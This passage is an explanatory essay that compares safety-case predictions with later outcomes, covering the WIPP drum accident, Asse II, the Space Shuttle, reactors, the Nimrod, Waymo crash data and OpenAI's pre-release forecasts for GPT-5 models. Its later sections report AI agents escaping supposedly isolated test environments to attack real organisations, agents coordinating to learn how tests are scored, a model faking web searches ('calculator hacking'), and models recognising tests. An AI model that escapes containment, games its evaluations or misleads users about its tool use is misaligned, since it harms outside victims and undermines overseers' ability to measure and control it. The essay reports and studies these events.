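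Convergence is a more realistic standard than an exact match, and it is hard to achieve with a model that has the wrong mechanism. But Chadwick and Noy built the 1996 models years later, when they already knew where the gas had gone, so these were not blind predictions. The later models also had less time to go wrong before 2008. A stronger test would use forecasts that the operator had deposited with the regulator before each survey. The operator of Northern Lights, a Norwegian store, began injecting carbon dioxide from industrial customers in August 2025, so it could still keep such a record almost from the start.

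## Accidents compared with their predicted frequency

Unlike a post-audit, which depends on planned measurements, an accident tests a safety case whether or not anyone was measuring. Investigators then look at parts of the system that routine monitoring never reaches. At the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, for example, a drum of waste burst underground late on 14 February 2014, after almost fifteen years of disposal, and released plutonium and americium.

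### The drum from Los Alamos

The drum held nitrate salts from the purification of plutonium at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Workers had mixed the salts with a wheat-based cat litter to soak up liquid. Nitrates supply oxygen to anything that can burn, and the mixture heated itself until the lid gave way. Tracy, Dustin and Ewing (2016), in *Reassess New Mexico's nuclear-waste repository*, report that investigators found "no evidence that any type of technical evaluation occurred" when the laboratory chose the litter, although someone there had pointed out that it was incompatible with nitrates. Green, in *New Mexico nuclear waste accident a 'horrific comedy of errors'*, reports that the laboratory also approved a neutralising chemical whose makers warned against mixing it with certain substances.

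The plant's rules barred drums whose contents could ignite or react, and its safety analysts wrongly assumed that the laboratories packing the drums would obey those rules. Investigators estimated that 70 to 100 per cent of the drum's radioactivity escaped into the room (Poppiti, Nelson and colleagues, 2017, *Analysis of a Radioactive Release in a Nuclear Waste Disposal Facility*). Less than 4 per cent reached the surface, where filters caught most of it. Twenty-one workers took in small amounts, and the highest dose was about that of a chest X-ray.

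Some radioactivity got past the filters because of another assumption, about ventilation. The plant normally blew unfiltered air up its exhaust shaft and switched to filters only when a monitor detected radioactivity. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (2014) explains why the safety case did not rely on the filters, the air monitors or the dampers that direct air through the filters. Analysts thought that a large underground release would come mainly from the roof falling on the drums, and that regular roof inspections would prevent this, so only small releases seemed credible.

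Equipment that the safety case does not rely on has to meet lower standards. The design allowed the dampers that closed off the route around the filters to leak up to 1,000 cubic feet a minute, or 1.7 per cent of the filtered flow of 60,000. After the accident, a sample taken downstream of the filters had about 0.6 per cent as much alpha radioactivity as one taken upstream. The dampers therefore seem to have leaked no more than their design allowed, and they would have passed an inspection against their specification.

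Only one air monitor was working underground. It had failed a test four days earlier, and staff had put it back into service on 12 February. When it raised the alarm at 11.14 p.m., the ventilation switched to the filters automatically, but within half an hour the operator disabled the monitor because it appeared to be malfunctioning. Managers did not tell people on the surface to take shelter until 9.34 the next morning. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Radiological Release Event at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP)* (2015) adds that staff sometimes delayed performance tests because they feared that equipment would fail and stop waste disposal. Delaying tests for this reason makes equipment look more reliable in the maintenance record than it is.

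The safety analysis had also become less cautious. Without clear justification, its latest revision left out 15 of the 22 accidents that the plant's design was supposed to cope with, and the board found that removing the roof fall was a mistake. Before anyone could go underground, the board wrongly presumed that a roof bolt or a partial collapse had broken the drum, the same accident that the analysts had concentrated on.

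### One accident in 200,000 years

Green repeats a claim by Robert Alvarez, a former DOE adviser, that a safety analysis from before the plant opened had predicted an accident like this once in 200,000 years. At that rate, the chance of one or more in the first 15 years would have been 15/200,000, or 0.000075.

*Probabilistic Safety Assessment of Operational Accidents at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Rucker, 2000) lists eleven accidents from DOE's safety analysis report, including a crane failure, a falling waste hoist, a punctured drum, an earthquake, an aircraft crash and a roof fall. DOE's analysts had estimated their frequencies with fault trees, which are diagrams that combine the failure probabilities of individual parts and actions into the probability of an accident.

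The figure of 200,000 years probably refers to another accident on the list, the spontaneous ignition of a drum underground. Its predicted rate appears to be 4.8 in a million per year, or once in 208,000 years. The main evidence is that the two figures are close, because Alvarez's remark, as Green reports it, does not name an accident. If so, the prediction was for an accident very close to what happened, since the analysts had considered a single drum igniting by itself underground.

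The predicted chance of 0.000075 applies only to this particular accident, not to every release from the plant. One of the eleven listed accidents, a crane failure, had a predicted rate of about 1 in 10,000 a year, so the predicted chance of at least one of the eleven within 15 years was at least 0.0015, about twenty times higher.

Green also calculates that the plant is on course for more than 13,000 such accidents in 200,000 years. That figure treats one event in 15 years as an exact rate. The usual 95 per cent interval after one event runs from about once in 590 years to once in less than three years. DOE has also since stopped the mixing that caused the accident. Even the lowest rate in the interval is more than 300 times the predicted one, so the prediction is in serious doubt, but the record gives little basis for choosing a replacement.

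The estimate may have gone wrong because drums are not independent. Rucker noticed that the drums in a shipment usually come from one source and contain nearly the same amount of radioactivity, whereas DOE's dose calculation assumed one full drum among many that were a tenth full. Their chemistry is also usually similar. After Los Alamos adopted a bad recipe, it filled hundreds of drums with it, each of which could have caught fire. DOE sealed the room after the accident partly because it feared that other drums might react.

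Estimates of the other accidents were no more stable. The original analysis estimated the frequency of an underground roof fall at 4.7 in ten million a year, or about once in two million years. The 2008 edition rated a roof fall in an active panel as "anticipated", which DOE defines as more than once a century. The two ratings differ by a factor of more than 20,000. The later rating probably ignored the measures that prevent roof falls, which may explain part of the gap, but neither figure deserves much confidence.

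### Why measurements of the rock gave no warning

DOE monitors ten quantities for the long-term safety case. Nine concern the salt, the groundwater, the land surface and drilling, and the tenth is the radioactivity of the waste. The radioactivity records would have looked normal because the fault lay in the absorbent. The drum had been underground for only two weeks, and nothing in the salt changed before it burst. More frequent readings, or the readings lost after 2014, would have made no difference.

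There were warnings elsewhere, in the packing procedures at Los Alamos, in an objection somebody raised there, and in a 2012 survey that found the plant's staff reluctant to report problems. A programme of opening a few drums from each source and comparing them with their paperwork might have caught the mistake.

DOE says the accident does not affect the repository's performance over 10,000 years. Tracy and colleagues agree that it need not, but they worry that nobody anticipated it, because the long-term calculation also depends on the chemistry of very mixed waste. DOE has placed more than 31,000 tonnes of magnesium oxide in the rooms to absorb carbon dioxide from rotting material, and the calculation assumes that no carbon dioxide is left to help plutonium dissolve. One badly mixed drum is weak evidence against that assumption, which concerns average conditions across whole rooms, but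 it is stronger evidence that DOE did not know what was in its drums.

### Water in the Asse II mine

Between 1967 and 1978, the operator of Asse II, a former salt mine in Lower Saxony, placed about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level waste there, some 47,000 cubic metres. It wrongly ruled out any inflow of water. This was a bold claim even at the time, because water had flooded the neighbouring Asse I shaft in 1906.

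In 1988 staff found brine entering the mine from the rock outside the salt. Earlier miners had dug chambers close to the southern edge of the deposit, in places leaving only a few metres of salt, and many had stood empty for decades. The surrounding rock pressed in, deforming the salt and opening cracks. In recent years about 12 cubic metres of brine have entered each day, and workers collect most of it and pump it out. In 2008 the public learned that the operator had known for years about radioactive brine in the mine, and the government replaced the operator.

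A 2013 law requires the waste to be retrieved before the mine closes, unless retrieval would put people at unacceptable risk. The Federal Company for Radioactive Waste Disposal, which now runs Asse II, published a plan in 2020 to start retrieval in 2033. It has not yet retrieved any waste, and first has to sink a new shaft and build a store on the surface.

Asse's operator ruled out an inflow of water without giving a probability, so nobody can calculate how improbable the later inflow was under that claim. A safety case that put the chance of inflow at 1 per cent would have raised the question of how to get the containers out again. With inflow ruled out, the operator tipped many of them into chambers in heaps.

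Asse also differs from the burst drum in that staff found the problem by ordinary observation. They could see the brine and measure how much flowed in each day. But they found it ten years after the last waste went in, too late to affect the decision to use the mine.

### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle allows a better numerical test because nobody disputes the number of flights or losses. NASA flew it 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two, *Challenger* in 1986 and *Columbia* in 2003, with everyone on board. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the first loss, found that engineers at NASA put the risk as high as about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

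If the probability of loss is p on every flight, the chance of at least two losses in 135 flights is

1 − (1 − p)¹³⁵ − 135p(1 − p)¹³⁴.

At the managers' estimate of 1 loss in 100,000 flights, the probability of two or more losses in the Space Shuttle's 135 flights is about one in a million. At the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, it is 0.39. The Shuttle had exactly two losses, which is about 260,000 times more probable at the engineers' rate than at the managers', so the record multiplies the odds in favour of the engineers' figure by 260,000. It does not show that 1 in 100 was exactly right, since the 95 per cent interval for the loss rate runs from about 1 in 560 to 1 in 19.

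The two groups reached their numbers differently. One safety official started from nearly 2,900 earlier rocket launches, of which about 1 in 25 had failed, and lowered the estimate to about 1 in 100 to allow for better parts and inspection. The managers relied on engineering judgement and on the argument that a vehicle carrying people must be extremely reliable. Even a crude record of similar systems was a much better guide than a judgement about how good the new system ought to be.

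Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts reconstructed the risk of each past flight by taking their latest model of the Shuttle and putting back the hardware and faults that flight had carried. They found a risk of roughly 1 in 10 on the early flights, falling to about 1 in 90 by the end. At 1 in 10, the chance of completing the 24 flights before *Challenger* without a loss was only 8 per cent, so either the early crews were lucky or the reconstruction is somewhat too pessimistic. The analysts also knew how both Shuttles had been lost, so this was not a blind prediction. But 24 flights without a loss could rule out only risks above about 1 in 8, so the record before 1986 did not contradict a figure of 1 in 10.

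The count of losses also left out many problems that NASA knew about from earlier flights. Hot gas had damaged the booster rockets' seals on several flights before it destroyed *Challenger*, and insulating foam had struck the Shuttle many times before a piece broke *Columbia*'s wing. Managers tended to treat each safe return as evidence of a safety margin. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

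### Reactor cores

Safety analysts calculate a nuclear reactor's core damage frequency, the yearly rate of accidents that overheat and damage its fuel. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 estimated it at about 1 in 20,000 a year. Many later studies of individual plants gave results between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. Fuel melted at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986, and in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in 2011. Analysts can count these as three accidents or five damaged cores.

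| Predicted rate per reactor-year | Expected number in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of five or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 32% | 5% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 1 | 8% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

Counting three accidents gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 in 32,000 to 1 in 2,300. A rate of 1 in 10,000 is well within that range, but 1 in 100,000 is very hard to defend as a world average. The last column is misleading because it treats the five cores as independent, when a single tsunami knocked out the power supplies of all three at Fukushima. The count of three is better for testing how often accidents happen, while the count of five is better for estimating how many cores will melt, as long as the calculation allows for several melting together.

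Much of the dispute is about which accidents to count. In 2012 Jos Lelieveld and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Chemistry left out Three Mile Island because they wanted the rate of major radioactive releases. They counted four meltdowns in 14,500 reactor-years, or about 1 in 3,600 reactor-years, and rounded the risk down to 1 in 5,000. Others add partial meltdowns at early or experimental reactors, such as Fermi 1 near Detroit in 1966 and Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, which raises the rate. Defenders of the predictions often exclude Chernobyl because its Soviet design had dangerous features that Western reactors lack.

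Each choice can be defended, but people usually make it after seeing the accidents. Excluding a type of reactor after it has failed always leaves the rest with a better record. To avoid picking one favourable count, the physicist Suvrat Raju used Bayesian methods in *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (2016) to compare the industry's predictions with the accident record. He concluded that the record rules out the predictions even if safety standards vary between countries and over time.

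The best defence of the predictions is that many of them covered only failures inside the plant, such as broken pipes and pumps, and left out earthquakes and floods. Fukushima does not contradict those predictions, but a safety case that treated them as the whole risk still understated it. The low estimates for individual modern plants also remain untested, because the worldwide average accident rate is weak evidence about any one reactor.

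### The United States precursor programme

In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, but the reactor was at low power and they found the mistake in time. Eighteen months later, the same combination of a stuck valve and a misreading melted much of the core at Three Mile Island.

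The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after a review group recommended learning more from near misses. Plant operators have to report certain failures. Analysts screen the reports, enter each event into a model of the plant, and calculate the probability that it would have led to core damage, given what had failed and what still worked. An event counts as a precursor if this probability is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand. The probability was about 0.2 for the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama and 1 for Three Mile Island.

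Adding up the precursors' probabilities gives an estimate of the accident rate based on far more data than accidents alone. Ten precursors in 100 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 10,000 probability of leading to an accident, would add up to 0.001 expected accidents, or 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The programme's first study, which covered 1969 to 1979, gave a rate between about 1 in 600 and 1 in 200 per reactor-year, at least thirty times the figure from the 1975 safety study. Industry reviewers objected that the analysts had underestimated operators' ability to recover, and argued for a much lower rate.

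That objection is valid because each probability comes from a model that is often closely related to the one being tested. If the model omits a route to core damage, it assigns events on that route too low a probability or leaves them out. An example came from Davis-Besse in 2002, when workers found that acid from leaking coolant had eaten a cavity through the reactor's thick steel lid, down to a lining less than a centimetre thick. The analysts rated it a significant precursor, but only after the discovery, because their models had not included this kind of damage.

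### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft from the 1960s, caught fire over Afghanistan minutes after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) concluded that fuel had most probably overflowed from a tank during refuelling and reached a pipe carrying very hot air from the engines. The bay where they met had no fire detector or extinguisher.

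The aircraft had a recent safety case, which BAE Systems had prepared for the Ministry of Defence between 2002 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The analysts had identified a possible fire in that bay but rated it improbable. When BAE Systems handed over the work, about 40 per cent of the hazards were still open and another 30 per cent were unclassified, and the review found that the company had not made this clear to its customer.

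The team preparing the Nimrod safety case had better information than most, because the fleet had been flying for more than thirty years. The records contained many fuel leaks, and in 2004 a hot-air pipe had burst on another Nimrod. But the review after the fire found a widespread assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because of its long service, so the work became documenting a conclusion that everyone already held. Thirty years without such a fire were evidence about its rate, but they didn't show that fuel could not reach the pipe. Somebody could have settled that by inspecting the bay and tracing where a leak would run.

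The review recommended shorter safety cases that the people who operate the system can understand and use. A longer document would hardly have helped, because the Nimrod's hazard was already in the safety case with the wrong rating. Comparing that rating with the leak records would have been a form of retrospective validation that required little effort.

### Evidence from failures

Monitoring can reveal changes only in quantities that somebody chose to measure. An accident can expose a process that the analysts excluded, a supplier who ignored the rules, or a barrier that is documented but largely missing in practice. It can also show faults combining in ways that no sensible list of monitoring parameters would have covered. Nine days before the drum burst in New Mexico, a truck had caught fire in another part of the mine, and the response left doors and bulkheads in unplanned positions.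 Poppiti and colleagues believe that this left some areas with little or no airflow, so that contamination spread further than it otherwise would have.

Investigators also have powers and money that routine reviewers lack, so they can demand letters, interview staff and test wreckage. But they know an accident happened, which makes the warnings look clearer than they were at the time. Late maintenance, missing tests and reluctant staff are probably common at plants that have never had a serious accident, and without checking those plants nobody can tell how much such faults raise the risk.

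The choice of cases creates a larger bias. The burst drum, Asse II and the Nimrod attract attention because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often safety cases fail. A large group of facilities will have an occasional accident even if every prediction is correct. The chance is higher because each safety case covers several kinds of accident. If 1,000 installations each have ten possible accidents, each with a true rate of 1 in 200,000 a year, the chance of at least one accident within 15 years is 53 per cent.

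The Shuttle and reactor comparisons largely avoid this problem because they include every flight and reactor-year. For repositories and military aircraft, an auditor would have to list the safety cases first, as Pennsylvania did with its coal permits, then record every predicted accident rate and count the accidents at all the sites. The auditor would also have to include accidents that the analysts had excluded, since Asse's operator never gave a rate for the accident that happened there.

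## Predictions about AI systems checked after release

The accident records of the Space Shuttle and of nuclear reactors could be compared with accident rates predicted beforehand. Most published checks of AI systems compare the system's record with a benchmark, such as the crash rate of human drivers. A driverless car can beat that benchmark and still crash five times as often as its developer expected, so only a comparison with the developer's own forecast tests the reasoning in a safety case. Most of the benchmark evidence comes from driverless cars. The few forecasts that have been checked against outcomes concern language models, the systems behind chatbots.

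### How far a driverless car would have to drive

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how much test driving would show that driverless cars are as safe as human drivers. If the cars drive M miles without a death, the 95 per cent upper limit on their death rate is 2.996/M, by the rule for a clean record. Americans were dying at a rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Setting the limit equal to that rate gives

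M = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover 21.9 million miles a year, so they would need about twelve and a half years to cover the distance. The distance changes little with the year chosen for the rate. RAND, which published the study, later gave a rate of 1.12 for 2015, which lowers the distance to 267 million miles.

One death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. If the cars' true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, they would need to drive roughly 5 billion miles for an even chance of showing that it is lower, at the same level of confidence. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars go on sale.

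### Waymo's record against human drivers

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, reports that its cars had driven almost exactly that distance, 271.3 million miles, without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in five US metropolitan areas. This does not complete the test that Kalra and Paddock described, which requires a record without deaths. Waymo does not yet report fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. The total also combines many versions of the software, so it is weaker evidence about the version now on the road.

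Less severe crashes are more common and allow a better comparison.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts are calculated from the crash reductions that Waymo publishes. The intervals reflect only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not uncertainty in the human crash rate, so the real uncertainty is larger.

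The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169. A cautious car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it has less control over the driver behind.

Waymo takes its human benchmark from police records in the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are never reported to the police, which raises the human injury-crash rate by nearly half. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74 per cent instead of 82, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

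### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. The preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) starts with 977 incidents that operators of driverless cars had reported to the federal government. At the time, operators had to report any physical contact, even scrapes that an ordinary driver would not mention, so the researchers read the descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police.

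Waymo had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower, with a 95 per cent interval of 60 to 75 per cent. Deciding from the descriptions which crashes were reportable was subjective, but the team counted doubtful cases as reportable, which raised Waymo's rate.

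The two comparisons use very different crash rates for human drivers. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in this difference. Most of the rest probably arises because Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to crowded city streets, while Teoh and colleagues use the average for the whole urban area. Waymo does better than the human drivers under both benchmarks, so the direction of the result is convincing, but I would not put much trust in the exact percentage.

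Small numbers of crashes also produce odd results. The institute found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 3 per cent above the human rate, but Waymo had only two crashes there. Waymo's rate for crashes with cyclists was 19 per cent above the human rate, but this was based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62 per cent lower to nearly four times as high. In Waymo's longer record, nine crashes injured cyclists, compared with an expected 65.

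Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the institute's 64 crashes had nobody inside to hurt, so a comparison of injury crashes partly measures how many people were present. Empty cars cannot explain the whole difference, because Waymo's airbag results show a similar reduction and airbags deploy in empty cars too.

The institute could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because no national rule requires operators to report mileage and the others publish little or none. Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, stopped running driverless cars in October 2023, the year one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough for the institute's count, but nobody outside the company can compare its rate with Waymo's without knowing its mileage. The best evidence therefore comes from a company that stayed in business and chose to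 publish its mileage.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all operators because mileage data is missing. This method can show that intersection crashes make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes, but not whether the cars crash less often. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that incident reports show which events occurred, but a safety comparison also requires the number of opportunities for them to occur.

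### What the critics dispute

Most of the criticism concerns what the crash rates leave out. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, thinks summary figures can serve as publicity and play down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. Other critics object to comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. A study of insurance claims that the insurer Swiss Re conducted with Waymo partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than recent car models with human drivers, and 92 per cent fewer than all cars.

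Crash rates per mile also don't account for any extra driving. Streetsblog's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026) notes that traffic injuries in San Francisco did not fall between 2023 and 2025. That is weak evidence, because many other things affect a city's total. Its stronger argument is that robotaxis may attract people who would have taken a bus or train. Waymo replies that total driving would have to rise by more than 80 per cent before crashes increased, but this is the wrong calculation. If Waymo's injury crash rate is 18 per cent of the human rate, 100 Waymo miles produce as many injury crashes as 18 human miles, so crashes increase whenever those 100 miles replace fewer than 18 miles of human driving. Trips that people would otherwise have made by car replace far more than that, but most trips they would have made by public transport replace less.

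Waymo calls its crash data "retrospective validation" and says that the results build confidence in the safety case it prepares before release. However, it does not appear to have published a predicted crash rate for any version of its software and then compared it with the actual rate. The closest it has come is a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. Those figures do not predict how often Waymo's cars would crash, and its safety data do not include a later check of them.

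### From a small test to a large deployment

Language models pose a harder version of the mileage problem, because a developer may test a model on thousands of prompts and then release it to millions of people. Suppose testers try 1,000 prompts and see no dangerous answer. By the rule for a clean record, up to 3 in 1,000 prompts could still produce one, which would mean as many as 30,000 dangerous answers in 10 million conversations.

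Testers can learn more by estimating how likely each prompt was to produce a dangerous answer. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so testers can estimate the chance of a particular answer even if it never appears. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest of these probabilities to forecast what a larger set of prompts would produce.

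In the example, the worst of the 1,000 prompts has a probability of e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000, of producing a dangerous answer. The testers compare it with the worst prompts in smaller samples and find that the exponent halves each time the sample grows a hundredfold. If the pattern continues, the worst of 100,000 prompts will have a probability of e⁻⁵, or about 1 in 150, and the worst of 10 million will have a probability of e⁻²·⁵, or about 1 in 12. Adding up the probabilities for all the prompts gives about six dangerous answers in 10 million conversations.

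A forecast of six is far more useful than "at most 30,000", but it depends on two assumptions that the clean test cannot check. The pattern has to continue over a ten-thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, and real users have to write prompts similar to the testers'. A new group of users with a different purpose could make the forecast useless even if the model stays the same.

### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4

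OpenAI has tried to solve the problem of unrealistic prompts by using real ones. It described an early form of this method, called "production evaluations", in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a fuller test, which is probably the closest thing in AI to retrospective validation.

The researchers take users' conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying information and cut each one off after a user message. The new model writes the next reply. Another model checks the replies for 20 types of misbehaviour, including forbidden sexual content and deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the researchers apply the same checks to the new model's real conversations to get the observed rate.

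They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5 released between August 2025 and March 2026. They made the forecasts for three versions after release. For GPT-5.4, they registered their predictions publicly on 6 March 2026, before its release. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new predictions on 20 April. These predictions were still blind, because nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

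The forecasts were usually within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. Three examples show the range of errors.

| Behaviour | Model | Forecast per 100,000 replies | Observed per 100,000 replies | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist content | GPT-5.1 (forecast made afterwards) | 1.3 | 2.0 | 1.5 times |
| Sexual content involving minors | GPT-5.1 (forecast made afterwards) | 4.6 | 9.4 | 2 times |
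| "Calculator hacking" | GPT-5.4 (blind) | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times |

The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The prediction was too optimistic. OpenAI had known about this behaviour since GPT-5.1, so the error did not come from overlooking it.

Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. Many of the errors remained when they had GPT-5.4 continue its own conversations in the simulation, so that the prompts were right. They estimate that with a perfect simulation, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging, because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But Williams and colleagues made this diagnosis after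 seeing the results, and only the next set of forecasts can test it.

### Was the forecast better than a simple guess?

Across 60 pairs of behaviours and models, the forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so even a crude method would get their order roughly right. A harder test is whether the forecasts are more accurate than assuming that each rate will match the previous model's.

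The researchers had registered the hypothesis that it would. They scored each forecast by how probable it had made the observed count. If the forecast rate is p and K of N replies are bad, the score is

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

and a lower score is better. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the simple assumption. The calculator error alone cost the simulation a little more than the whole difference in average score.

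The method was more useful for behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Its forecast was closer than the simple assumption in 8 of 11 such cases. It also predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. Developers most need to know about these changes, but nobody knows in advance which behaviours will change, so developers cannot use the forecast only where it works best.

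The comparison with the usual test shows why the original predictions need to be kept. The forecasts registered before release did better than the usual test on seven of nine behaviours, which was not statistically significant. The April forecasts did better on eight, which was significant. After seeing the results, the team corrected a mistake that had made the usual test look worse than it was, and the count fell to six. Williams and colleagues say that this result should not count as confirmation, although it is still just below the usual threshold for significance. They deserve credit for making all three versions public.

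The simulation is also harder to recognise than ordinary tests, which matters because models increasingly recognise those and may behave differently in them. When the researchers asked a model to sort conversations into tests and real use, it labelled at least 98.9 per cent of the ordinary tests correctly. It labelled 5.1 per cent of the simulated conversations as tests, almost the same as the 5.4 per cent for real ones.

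Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work because they do not have OpenAI's conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether public conversations could replace them. In the main study, predictions from a public collection from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for predictions from OpenAI's recent data. That is accurate enough to catch a developer whose published rates are wrong by a factor of ten, but not one who misstates them by half.

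### Test environments that were not isolated

Both kinds of evidence discussed so far concern a system in public use. Developers also claim that a model being tested before release can do no harm because it is cut off from the outside world. A single counterexample can refute this claim, and several occurred in the summer of 2026. They involved agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks using software tools.

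Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, which measures the abilities of AI models, published an independent investigation on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

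Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests going back to April. It attributed the breaches to wrongly set up tests. Of the four causes of a deviation, this was a system not built as described, and a review of the written test plan would not have found it.

The incidents refuted the assumption that the tests were isolated from the internet, and METR's findings refuted the assumption that the agents were isolated from one another. The second failure matters because the statistics assume independent trials. If 1,200 independent agents all behaved well, the upper limit on the rate of bad behaviour would be 0.25 per cent. But if the agents share messages and copy each other, they may amount to little more than one trial, and a clean result would then provide almost no evidence about that rate. An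 agent that learns how the scoring works can also spoil the measurement.

The developers changed their practices as well as their assumptions. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic halted outside tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After incidents with a model built for long tasks, OpenAI also suspended the model's internal use, began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single steps, and turned the observed failures into new tests. Such tests are useful, but they cover only known problems. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent reached an outside service during training, so the revised assumption about isolation had also failed.

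This evidence doesn't show how often tests lead to escapes, because nobody has published how many tests the developers ran in the same months without an escape, or how carefully they looked for escapes. OpenAI identified its own agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim made it public. An escape that damaged nothing, or harmed someone who did not notice, might still be unknown.

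### Harm that nobody counts

OpenAI's forecasts have the same blind spot. One model checks the replies both before and after release. If it misses half of all bad replies, the forecast and the observed rate are both halved and still agree. Their agreement shows that the simulation resembles the product, but the count of bad replies may still be incomplete.

If the checker misses more of a newer model's bad replies, the result could look like progress. Suppose two successive models each give 100 bad replies per 100,000. The checker catches 80 from the older model but only 40 from the newer one, whose intentions are harder to detect. The measured rate halves, although the true rate has not changed. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that detecting deception often relies on reading the model's written reasoning, and that future models may reason less openly.

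The study also leaves out many conversations, including those of business customers, programmers who build on OpenAI's models, users who refuse to share their data and anyone who attaches a file. In the conversations it covers, the team found no new type of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. With a sample of about 700,000 replies, the audit could reliably detect only types that occur at least about 3 times in 100,000, assuming it notices anything that appears ten times or more. A type just below that limit could occur nearly 3,000 times in 100 million replies. A simulation of a million conversations would have less than a one in ten chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million.

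Finally, the checker counts bad replies rather than injuries or losses. Someone who follows wrong medical advice from a chatbot and becomes ill may never connect the two, and the conversation may look harmless to the checker. Harm from driverless cars is easier to audit, since their sensors record collisions and operators have to report injuries. But there is no crash to report after a near miss or when a stopped taxi delays an ambulance.

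## Building later checks into AI safety cases

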